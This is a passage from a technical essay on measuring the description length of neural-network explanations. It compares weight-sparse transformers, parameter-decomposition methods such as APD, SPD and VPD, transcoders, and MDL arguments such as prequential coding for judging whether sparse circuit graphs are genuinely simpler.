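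At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit, which is few enough for someone who didn't know the task to trace. A circuit that counts nested brackets is less isolated. Its six channels have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their simplified account have another 1,217.

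Fixing every node outside a circuit at its average activation left performance on the task intact, while removing the circuit severely damaged performance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a complete test of faithfulness, because using average activations can hide variation that the network depends on.

In these models, sparse connections and sparse activations tended to occur together. Activations in the shared stream became sparser as the weights did, even though the stream had no activation limit of its own. Adding some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between pretraining loss and circuit size, but adding too much made it worse.

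The researchers also tried restricting each node in a circuit to two values, or one bit of precision. Among models with the same total number of weights, including zeros, those with more non-zero weights generally tolerated this better. The results were very noisy, but they raise the possibility that removing connections forces the remaining units to carry more information in their exact values. This would make the description of the activations longer in the joint code.

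The main drawback is that sparser models have a higher pretraining loss at a fixed total size. To reach the same capability as dense models, they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the capability of frontier models, and haven't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

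They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one, by training the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary, and they chose the features by hand.

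### From edge counts to bits

None of these three projects reports a total description length in bits. The Local Interaction Basis project counts edges over a whole data set, Farnik and colleagues count large slopes per token, and Gao and colleagues count edges per task. Gao and colleagues come closest to a code length, noting in a footnote that the number of bits needed to specify the non-zero weights grows roughly as L0 · log N, where L0 is the number of non-zero weights and N is the total number of weights.

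At a density of one non-zero weight in 1,000, an ideal code uses about 11.4 bits to give the position of each non-zero weight. An eight-bit value brings the total to 19.4 bits. A dense model needs only 8 bits per weight, so a sparse model has the shorter description if it matches a dense model with more than about 2.4 weights for every non-zero weight in the sparse one. Doubling the total number of weights while keeping the number of non-zero weights (L0) fixed adds only one bit per non-zero weight, or about 5%. Gao and colleagues found that larger models with the same L0 had both a lower loss and smaller circuits.

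The sixteenfold difference in circuit size would probably be smaller in bits. In a network with a billion possible connections, each edge of a sparse circuit takes 38 bits, 30 to locate it and 8 for its weight. A dense circuit has nearly all the possible connections between its nodes, so once the sender has named the nodes, each edge takes only 8 bits. Sixteen dense edges therefore take 128 bits, about 3.4 times as many as one sparse edge. Including the bits needed to name the dense circuit's nodes, or using a better code for the sparse circuit's edges, would increase this factor. But pruning individual edges from the dense circuit might reduce it, since the count includes every connection between its nodes, however weak.

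The pretraining loss of a language model is also the average code length of the next token under the model's predictions, usually measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). The weights and the encoded text therefore form another two-part code, similar to the one for two layers.

The models that Gao and colleagues compared have between 0.9 and 14.8 million non-zero weights. At about 20 bits per weight, describing the 13.9 million extra weights of the densest models takes 278 million bits, or 0.008 bits for each of the roughly 35 billion training tokens. A model with 14.8 million non-zero weights would therefore give a shorter total description than one with 0.9 million if its loss were 0.006 nats per token lower. Losses in the comparison span a few tenths of a nat across all sizes and densities, so the shortest description of the text would very likely come from a model with more connections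 than is best for interpretability.

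## The bits needed to describe the weights used on an input

The codes for connections used the same number of bits for every weight and sent all of the weights. Both choices can waste bits. The output depends less on some weights than on others, so those weights need less precision, and a network may use only a small fraction of its weights on any one input.

### Weights that tolerate noise

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, found the right precision for each weight by adding noise to it. During training, each weight is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training adjusts both numbers. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a broader Gaussian for weights in general, for instance with mean zero and standard deviation s. Sending the weight then takes an average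 of

log₂(s/σ) + (σ² + μ² − s²)/(2s² · ln 2)

bits. With s = 1 and μ = 0.5, this is 2.8 bits if σ is 0.1 and 6.1 bits if σ is 0.01. A weight with μ = 0 and σ = s takes no bits, because the receiver can draw it from the agreed distribution.

Training minimizes the sum of the bits needed to describe the weights and the bits needed to correct the network's errors. More noise in the weights shortens their description but lengthens the corrections, so a weight ends up with few bits if the output tolerates a lot of noise in it.

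This code still describes the weights for the whole data set. A weight that stores a rare fact lengthens the message even if we only want to explain an input unrelated to that fact. To describe only the weights used on one input, we first need to divide all the weights into parts that the network uses separately.

### Rank as a measure of complexity

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and splits that vector into a sum of C vectors of the same length, called parameter components. A component can have non-zero entries in any layer. On each input, a few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output.

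Braun and colleagues derive the training objective from MDL. Suppose first that each component is a single rank-one matrix. Multiplying the incoming activations by this matrix projects them onto one direction and outputs a proportional multiple of another direction to the next layer. To describe an input, the sender gives the index of each active component and its attribution, an estimate of how much it affects the output, with α bits of precision. This takes α + log₂ C bits per active component, where C is the number of components. The bound for SAE features is the same, with features in place of components.

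If two rank-one components are almost always active together, the sender can merge them and save an index. The pair then takes log₂ C + 2α bits instead of 2·log₂ C + 2α. In general, the description length for one input is the sum of

log₂ C + α · rank

over the active components, where the rank of a component is the total over all its matrices.

We use rank to measure complexity because it is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to a given matrix. Unlike the number of non-zero weights, it doesn't depend on which directions we choose as units. But it is an imperfect measure, since a short rule can describe some full-rank matrices, such as the identity matrix.

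In this derivation, α is the precision of an attribution, but Braun and colleagues then treat it as a setting for how finely to divide the network. If α is zero, extra rank takes no bits, so all components merge into one, which is the original network. As α grows, merging becomes harder to justify, and in the limit all components have rank one. The MDL principle therefore determines the size of the components only after someone chooses α.

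The number of active components and their ranks are whole numbers, so gradient descent can't minimize them directly. APD estimates each component's attribution from the slope of the output with respect to the weights. It then runs the network with only the k components that have the largest attributions and trains their output to match the original network's. In place of the rank, it penalizes the singular values of each matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. A third term keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights.

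### Results on toy models

Braun and colleagues first tested APD on the toy model of superposition, in which five features pass through two dimensions. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so the ideal components are the individual columns. APD's components had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with these columns (1 means identical directions), but they were about 11% too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were 6.5% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could not have found these columns because it gives at most two components in the first case and ten in the second.

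In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had to approximate 100 functions, one for each input feature. Most of the components that APD found computed a single function using many neurons. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at random, the output barely changed as long as they kept the components for the active features. Otherwise, the error rose sharply.

Some components also contained part of a second function, depending on how many components APD could use per input. With an average of 1.28 active components per input, APD spread some functions over several components. With an average of 1, which matches the average number of active features, more components computed two complete functions. When Braun and colleagues divided the neurons between two layers, APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them combined two functions.

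Each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network, so APD is impractical for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces whole components with subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of single weight matrices that can later be grouped into components. SPD also replaces attributions and the fixed k with a learned score called causal importance, which it tests by weakening unimportant subcomponents by random amounts. In the same two models of superposition, the resulting pieces had the right length to within about 1%.

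SPD and APD also decomposed the 100-function network differently. APD split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that matter together on nearly every input and so form a single component of rank 50. The SPD paper describes this as more accurate and attributes APD's result to a poor choice of k. Yet on an input with one active feature, APD's version has the shorter description, because it uses one small piece of the matrix instead of all 50 ranks. A short description was therefore not enough to find the right parts.

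### Causal importance and the five losses

Bushnaq and colleagues extended SPD to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in a text. If g is 0, removing any fraction of the subcomponent at that position should leave the output unchanged. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. To test these scores, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

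m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. Fully important subcomponents therefore keep their full strength, while fully unimportant ones can have any strength from zero to full.

A separate network computes g from the language model's activations. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. These weights don't lengthen the description, because the sender can list the important subcomponents directly, but they do increase the computation needed to find the description.

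VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance scores with five losses:

- The stochastic reconstruction loss measures how much the output changes when every r is random.
- The adversarial reconstruction loss measures the change for values of r that an optimizer has chosen to make it as large as possible.
- The importance loss is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the sum more like a count of the subcomponents in use.
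- The frequency loss penalizes subcomponents that are important at many positions.
- The last loss penalizes the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

VPD treats this remaining difference as an extra component with an importance of zero, so the components always add up exactly to the original weights. The network must also work when the extra component is partly or completely missing.

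Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversarial loss because random values of r rarely include the worst combinations. When they trained without it, an optimizer could find combinations of unimportant subcomponents whose removal made the output worse than random guessing.

### Why frequent use takes more precision

The importance loss can leave two unrelated circuits in one subcomponent. This can happen when the model never uses the circuits at the same position and both fit into one rank-one matrix. Splitting this matrix in two wouldn't reduce the importance loss, because one of the two parts would still be important wherever the original was. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some decompositions, where a subcomponent took part in one computation when the activations pointed strongly along its input direction and in an unrelated one when they pointed the opposite way.

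The frequency loss encourages such splits. Like Hinton and van Camp's code, its justification starts from the precision that a weight needs. Rounding a subcomponent to b bits per number leaves an error proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. Suppose that an error of size δ changes the output by an amount proportional to δⁿ at every position where the subcomponent is important, and not at all elsewhere. If it is important at S positions, the total change is proportional to S · 2⁻ⁿᵇ. To keep this below a fixed limit, b must be at least

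(1/n) · log₂ S + a constant.

Each doubling of S therefore adds 1/n bits to every number in the subcomponent. If the unrounded subcomponents reproduce the output exactly, n is normally 2, because the measured change is then at its minimum and grows with the square of a small error. The precision then grows as ½ · log₂ S, the same rate as in the code that Fel and colleagues use for dictionaries.

If the description of every position includes the weights used there, the total length contains a term proportional to S · log₂ S, where S is the number of positions at which a subcomponent is important. If f is the frequency, or the share of positions at which the subcomponent is important, this term is proportional to f · log₂ f plus a multiple of f that the importance loss can absorb. For example, in training batches of 32,768 positions, a subcomponent that is important at half of them adds 16,384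 × 14 to the frequency loss. Two subcomponents that are each important at a quarter of the positions add 16,384 × 13 in total, or 7% less.

This derivation combines two ways of sending the weights. If the sender transmits each subcomponent once for the whole data set, the extra precision also adds to the message only once. If the sender transmits the weights again for every position, it could choose the precision for that position alone, and the precision wouldn't depend on S. The term f · log₂ f appears only if the precision is chosen for the whole data set but the bits are counted at every use.

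Coding the indices would instead favor frequent use, because an ideal code uses log₂(1/f) bits to identify a subcomponent used with frequency f. Doubling the frequency shortens the index by one bit but adds half a bit of precision to each number in the subcomponent. Even the smallest subcomponents in this model contain 1,536 numbers, so the extra precision adds at least 768 bits. The penalty on frequent use therefore depends on counting the weights at every use. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the form of this penalty largely by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best choice.

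### A language model in subcomponents

The decomposed language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. About 28 million of them are in the 24 weight matrices that VPD decomposed, and most of the rest are in the token embeddings. Training started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 were still live, meaning their average causal importance was above one millionth. An average of 205 subcomponents, about 2.1% of the live ones, had a causal importance above zero at each position.

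Naming 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents takes at most 13.3 bits each, or about 2,720 bits in total, and roughly 1,440 if their order is left out. But a receiver without the dictionary also needs the subcomponents themselves. Each contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so 205 of them contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million, which is 36 to 90 times fewer than the 28 million in the original matrices. All the live subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the whole dictionary may well contain more numbers than the original matrices.

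The 205 subcomponents also cover only one position. The model's output there depends partly on computations at earlier positions, which often use other subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how well the model predicts text with different parts of the decomposition in place. For each result, they also used the original model's training history to find what share of its training compute that model had needed to reach the same loss. Every row below except the first leaves out the small remaining difference between the decomposition and the original weights.

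| Subcomponents kept | Loss, nats per token | Share of the original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

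The count of 205 corresponds to the fourth row. With only these subcomponents, the loss is 0.23 nats (0.33 bits) per token higher than the original model's. The original model had already reached this higher loss after 11.8% of its training, so the short description describes a noticeably worse model. The subcomponents with an importance between 0 and 0.1 contribute almost nothing to its performance, which suggests that the description could be a little shorter at the same quality.

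The adversarial test was much harder to pass. It used an optimizer to search for the strengths of the unimportant subcomponents that changed the predictions most, with the same values of r for all 128 sequences in a batch. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats per token after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

KL divergence is the average number of extra bits (or nats) needed to encode tokens using the altered model's predictions when the tokens follow the original model's predictions. A divergence of 0.83 nats is 1.2 extra bits per token, and 40.2 nats is 58 bits. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would add at most 15.6 bits. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore make the model assign extremely low probabilities to tokens that the original considers likely.

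### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of an MLP from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. A cross-layer transcoder also contributes to the outputs of later MLPs. The researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the model's loss increased.

At the same sparsity, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to predict each layer's activations. This was true whether sparsity was measured as the number of active parts per module, the number per reconstructed MLP output or the total number of active parameters. But unlike these transcoders, VPD was trained to preserve the model's final predictions.

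When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. So VPD doesn't offer a generally better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

VPD's results were more stable, though. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations that earlier transcoders had altered. Those trained on altered activations also did badly on the original ones. VPD increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three conditions in the comparison, which included replacing one MLP at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues think the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which can preserve the output without matching what each MLP does.

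### Two receivers

VPD's subcomponents each belong to a single weight matrix, although a mechanism may use several. To find components that span matrices, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents so as to minimize

Σᵢ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α · rᵢ).

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which at least one member of group i is important, and rᵢ is the group's total rank. The expression has the same form as the APD objective, but its two terms are interpreted as messages to different receivers.

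One receiver gets descriptions for a whole data set. The sender transmits all k components once, then needs only log₂ k bits to name each one used on an input. The other receiver gets the description of a single input and doesn't already have the components, so the message must include the numbers in each component used, and its length grows with their rank. The setting α determines how much the second receiver's message length counts relative to the first's.

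Bushnaq and colleagues care about both because they assume that people find it easier to understand one input if fewer numbers are involved, and easier to combine explanations of many inputs if the same components recur.

Merging two subcomponents saves an index when both are important. When only one is, the second receiver gets the other's numbers for nothing. For two subcomponents that are important equally often, with k large, merging shortens the total if

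α < c/(1 − c) · (log₂ k)/2,

where c is the share of positions important to one at which the other is important too. With 9,972 groups, an α of 1 merges the pair if c is above 13%. The threshold is 51% if α is 7, and 90% if α is 60.

If α were the actual number of bits in a subcomponent's weights, it would be at least 1,536 × 8 = 12,288, and the two subcomponents would have to coincide more than 99.9% of the time to be grouped. α must therefore be far below the true length of the second message for the groups to be useful. If α is zero, only the message to the first receiver counts, and everything merges into one component that takes no bits to name.

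The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time, usually choosing one of the merges that shorten the description most. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further merging began to lengthen the description. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents on their own. The method counts only subcomponents important at the same position in the text, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions.

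### One component per input

The grouping formula doesn't count the bits needed to send the components themselves. This omission allows memorization, as it did for a dictionary with one entry per token. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that memorizes in this way. For each input, it has a low-rank component whose weights produce exactly the right output on that input, and whose importance is 1 on that input and 0 on all others. A final component, whose importance is always 0, makes the components sum to the original weights.

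This decomposition reproduces each output with a single component, and its components add up to the network's weights. But the components amount to a lookup table, and one could construct them without looking inside the network.

A network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, shows why the ablation test excludes the memorizing decomposition. For three inputs, that decomposition could have one component of 2 for each input and a fourth component of −4. On the first input, the first component alone gives the correct weight of 2, as do all four together. But adding only the second component to the first makes the weight 4, and adding only the fourth makes it −2. Both weights give the wrong output, although the added components are supposedly unimportant on this input.

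All four components would have to be important on every input to pass the ablation test. The decomposition that doesn't memorize, a single component of 2, then has the shorter description. So the test rules out memorization even though the code length doesn't include the dictionary.

Braun and colleagues had already described a similar case, in which the components are unrelated expert networks for different tasks and a final component makes the sum correct. They also argued that unused components should be removable partially and in any combination, but APD only estimated from its attributions whether this was possible.

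The stricter requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one input, and another set explains the output on a second. If unimportant components can't change the output, the two sets together still give the right output on both inputs. Without this property, short descriptions of many inputs might never combine into a description of the network.

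However, a decomposition can be sensible without being completely robust. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits still add a little noise. If 100 of them each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is usually around 0.1 in size. An optimizer that removes only the negative contributions leaves about 0.5, which may change the output. The evaluation therefore uses the same r for a whole batch, so that the optimizer has to find flaws that affect many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, and it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for its explanations to make sense.

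Some evidence suggests that VPD at least avoids splitting its parts indefinitely. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 were important at least once per million tokens. (The figure of 9,972 uses a different threshold.) The number of live transcoder features, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

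Even when the number is stable, the subcomponents themselves can differ between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the best matches between the subcomponents' input and output directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. They acknowledge that several different decompositions may fit the network about equally well.

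### Weights and computation

A short list of important weights doesn't describe how they work together. An MLP's neurons add up contributions from several subcomponents before applying a non-linear function, so the subcomponents' joint effect is generally not the sum of their separate effects. But describing 205 subcomponents takes the same number of bits whether they work independently or all interact at the same neurons.

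Bushnaq and colleagues use attribution graphs to trace how strongly subcomponents influence one another, but one could not compute the model's output from such a graph alone. Their preliminary study suggests that the interactions at neurons may be simpler than the worst case, though they don't consider the evidence definitive.

They therefore call the description length of the weights used on an input "merely a proxy measure" for the description length of the computation. They have no reason to think that limiting the rank and penalizing frequent use are the best ways to keep subcomponents simple, and they don't know of a general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

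## Whether a shorter description is a reason to prefer a sparse graph

Two graphs can describe the same network to the same tolerance in different numbers of bits. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two hypotheses that fit equally well, favours the graph with the shorter description. Gauderis and colleagues argue that shorter descriptions of a network also tend to be easier for people to understand. Both arguments support a sparse graph only if it takes fewer bits than the alternatives, and a dense matrix of rank 4 can take fewer bits than a sparse matrix.

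### What Occam's razor offers

In statistics, short hypotheses have an advantage because there are few of them. At most 2ᴸ hypotheses have a description of exactly L bits, so when L is small, it is unlikely that any of them will fit a large data set by luck. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) illustrates this with handwritten digits given random labels. A network can memorise these labels and reach high accuracy on its training data. But a code that counts bits for the weights as well as the labels saved nothing on the random labels, while it clearly compressed the true ones.

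We can put a number on this advantage. Suppose that an explanation of a network takes L bits under a code fixed in advance, and that someone compares its predictions with the network's outputs on n randomly chosen inputs. With 95% probability, its error rate on new inputs from the same source is higher than on these n by at most

√((L · ln 2 + 3) / (2n)).

For n = 100,000, this margin is 5.9 percentage points for a 1,000-bit explanation and 18.6 points for a 10,000-bit one, so the shorter explanation has the better guarantee.

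However, anyone who has the network can also test the explanation on 100,000 inputs that were not used to choose it. The term with L then drops out, and the margin shrinks to 0.4 points however long the explanation is. Occam's razor helps most when data are scarce, and new inputs for a trained network are usually easy to get. Both margins cover only the explanation's outputs on inputs from the same source. Its internal steps may differ from the network's even if all the outputs match.

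A second argument is that people may find the regularities in a short description natural if human learning follows MDL, as Abudy and colleagues argue. They cite experiments in which people learn new words from very few examples. But these experiments test which patterns people infer from examples, which is a different task from reading a circuit diagram.

### The parsimony criterion

Gauderis and colleagues measure the length of an explanation as R(M) + I(M), where R(M) is the representation cost of a diagram M (the bits for its wiring and boxes) and I(M) is their separate term for how hard its contents are to explain to a person. Now replace M with another diagram M′ that computes the same function and has a smaller R. By their parsimony criterion, M′ gives the more concise explanation if and only if

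R(M) − R(M′) ≥ I(M′) − I(M).

This criterion is the inequality R(M′) + I(M′) ≤ R(M) + I(M) with its terms rearranged, so it follows from the definition of the total. It is useful because it identifies what someone would have to measure, but it gives no reason to expect that a shorter diagram will meet it.

Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a classifier for animals and colours, where cutting the colour box off from the shared box shortens the description by 80 bits. The separated diagram is therefore the better explanation unless it is more than 80 bits harder to interpret. They reason that separating the two paths doesn't make them harder to interpret, which is plausible for such a simple diagram. But they don't calculate I, the difficulty of interpretation, for either version, and there is no established way to do so.

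The criterion compares values of R + I, which Gauderis and colleagues prove only to be an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation. In their formalism, the explanation of a whole diagram depends only on the function it computes. M and M′ compute the same function, so strictly they have the same overall explanation, with the same shortest description. The refinement shortens one way of deriving that explanation from parts and wiring. This may well be the right thing to shorten, because a reader has to work through the parts.

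### Building human difficulty into the code

Gauderis and colleagues can guarantee that a shorter diagram meets the criterion if the code is what they call comonotonic. Under such a code, whenever M′ takes no more bits than M, it is also no harder for people to interpret. The right-hand side of the criterion is then zero or negative, so any reduction in R is enough.

This condition is stronger than necessary, because a diagram can be slightly harder to interpret and still have the lower total. It is also hard to establish that a code is comonotonic, because we would need to know which of any two diagrams people find harder to interpret. If we knew that, we could choose between them without counting bits.

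Gauderis and colleagues suggest giving shorter codewords to representations that one expects to be interpretable, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical ones. A sparse graph then has a short description partly because the designer of the code believed that sparse graphs are easy to understand, so the short description can't count as evidence for that belief.

The belief rests on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most of an intelligent system's important behaviour if its implicit knowledge stays within some limit of complexity. The intuition is that a network solves a task by exploiting regularities in the task, and that people often have concepts for the same regularities.

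Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that people can understand the behaviour, not that the shortest description is the one they will understand. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of replacing components that correspond to human concepts in a simple, linear way with non-linear ones, which may save bits but make the result harder to interpret.

They stress that none of their formal results assume the conjecture. If a network's components have no simpler interpretation, a search with a comonotonic code will fail to find a shorter diagram, and the failure will be informative. But this holds only if the code is comonotonic. If the code is based on a wrong guess about what humans find difficult, the search can return a diagram that is shorter but harder to understand.

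For readers who doubt the conjecture, Gauderis and colleagues offer a version of MDL that treats the preference for interpretable representations as a hope instead of a belief. If the guess is wrong, the code is longer than necessary, but the usual worst-case guarantees still hold. Those guarantees limit the number of wasted bits, but they don't limit how much harder the diagram becomes to understand.

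They also note that compression has often produced interpretable results. One of their examples is the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, which do have small, readable circuits. But Gao and colleagues selected for few connections, not few bits, and at the scale of their training data, a denser model would probably give the shortest total description.

### Sparse forms of dense networks

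The remaining step in the argument is that a suitable sparse graph exists. For this, Gauderis and colleagues rely on the theorem that every function computable in polynomial time breaks down into at most polynomially many simple functions of a few variables each. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) prove the theorem in *Position* and call functions that break down this way compositionally sparse. Their proof translates the computation into a circuit of logic gates, each with a limited number of inputs.

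Danhofer and colleagues use the theorem to explain why deep networks can approximate functions of many variables. To approximate a compositionally sparse function of d variables to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters, while a deep network that matches the function's sparse structure needs about d·ε⁻². For ten variables and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, these come to 10 billion and 1,000 parameters.

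But the theorem is too general to justify preferring one trained network over another, because a dense network is also a function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. In a dense linear layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, each output is a sum of 1,024 products, which takes 1,023 additions of two numbers each. If every product and addition becomes a node, no node has more than two inputs. The new graph has about 2.1 million nodes and 3.1 million edges, or roughly one in 700,000 of the possible edges between its nodes. It is extremely sparse, but it has three times as many edges as the original layer and is no easier to understand.

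Some dense layers can be rewritten as much smaller sparse graphs. For example, ten layers in which each unit adds or subtracts two values in the previous layer can compute the same outputs as the 1,024 × 1,024 Hadamard matrix, with 20,480 connections instead of about a million. But a network that applies the matrix in one step doesn't go through those ten stages, so the sparse graph would misdescribe how the network computes its outputs, even though it reproduces them exactly.

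Danhofer and colleagues say that training may be unable to find a sparse form even if one exists. In 1986, Goldreich and others showed that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, no efficient algorithm can learn from examples alone every function that has a small logic circuit. Many narrower classes of function can be learned, and it helps if the training data show the intermediate steps. Danhofer and colleagues hypothesize that predicting text one token at a time encourages networks to build complex outputs from simple parts.

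### Changing the language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. For general-purpose programming languages, the invariance theorem limits this difference. A program written in one language also runs in another if we put an interpreter in front of it, so the length of the shortest program for an object changes by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every object.

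The constant can easily be larger than the differences we care about. If the interpreters in the two directions take c₁ and c₂ bits, both languages are certain to give the same object the shorter description only when the lengths differ by more than c₁ + c₂. If each interpreter took 10,000 bits, which would be very compact, the threshold would be 20,000 bits. The rank-4 matrix and the sparse edge list differ by about 8,200 bits, and the two classifier diagrams differ by 80.

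A change of language is less likely to reverse a large difference in description length. The same edge list is about 8.3 million bits shorter than a dense matrix with no pattern, and no reasonable change of language would reverse that. But the theorem applies only to the shortest programs in general-purpose languages. Edge lists and low-rank factors are much more limited codes, and no constant bounds the difference between the lengths they give.

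One response to the objection that description length depends on the choice of language is to fix the language before looking at any graphs and then check the result in several others. If a sparse graph has the shorter description in all of them, the choice of language is unlikely to be the reason. Another response is to choose a language that matches how people think. The objection then becomes an empirical question about whether people do think that way.

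Blier and Ollivier point out that the same model can have many encodings, some of them very long, and that a good model in the MDL sense needs only one good encoding. A long list of connections is therefore weak evidence that a dense network is complex.

### Codes that list no connections

Some efficient codes for networks don't describe the connections at all. In prequential coding, a sender transmits the labels of a data set to a receiver who already has the inputs. Both start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first block of labels without a trained model, for instance by treating all labels as equally likely. Both then train the network on that block and use its predictions to encode and decode the next one, and so on. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the same network as the sender, although the sender never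 transmitted any weights.

Blier and Ollivier compared this code with several others on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The figures are in thousands of bits, and those for 32-bit and compressed weights are lower bounds because they leave out the labels.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten labels equally likely | 199 | 166 |
| Every weight at 32 bits | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
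| Weights after network compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Noisy weights, as in Hinton and van Camp | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

(The paper's text gives 24.1 instead of 22.2 for noisy weights on MNIST.) Network compression includes methods such as removing connections and rounding the remaining weights. The compressed weights for MNIST still took about 100 times as many bits as the whole prequential message, and the networks behind that message had better test accuracy. Listing the edges of a sparse graph makes little sense if the only aim is the shortest message.

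*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes prequential coding as a way to encode data without a separate description of the model. The model's share of the message can still be estimated afterwards. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) does this by plotting the bits per label as training data accumulate and taking the area between this curve and the final loss. Suppose the first 1,000 labels take 1.5 bits each, the next 9,000 take 0.4 and the last 50,000 take 0.1, for a total of 10,100 bits. At the final rate, all 60,000 labels would take 6,000 bits, so the model's estimated share is the remaining 4,100. This estimate depends on how quickly the network learns, however many connections it has.

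Blier and Ollivier assumed informally that a prequential message contains a description of the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this claim, in which the extra bits in the message are an upper bound on a code length for the trained weights. The code is based on the distribution of weights that the training algorithm tends to produce, so a dense network that training often reaches has a shorter description than a sparse one that training almost never reaches.

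Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derives a different count from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. The usual count of ½ · log₂ n bits per parameter for n observations is too high for neural networks, because many of their parameters are redundant. For example, two linear connections in series with weights w₁ and w₂ multiply their input by w₁·w₂. Any two weights with the same product have the same effect, so only the product needs to be sent. For a billion observations, this takes about 15 bits instead of 30.

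The local learning coefficient generalises this idea. It measures how quickly the region of nearly equivalent weights shrinks as the tolerated increase in loss gets smaller. Specifying a point in a larger region takes fewer bits. Urdshals proves that there is a two-part code whose number of extra bits depends on this coefficient for large data sets. Two graphs with the same number of edges can therefore have different description lengths, even if neither has a visible pattern, because the weights of one can vary more without raising the loss much.

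Supporters of sparse graphs can reasonably reply that someone who wants to know which units affect which others needs a description with parts, such as a list of connections. A prequential message gives the receiver a trained network without explaining it, and the local learning coefficient is a single number for the whole network. But making this reply means giving up the claim that sparse graphs are preferable because they are short. They would be preferable because people can use them, and their length would matter only in comparison with other descriptions that people can use.

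### Readers with limited computation

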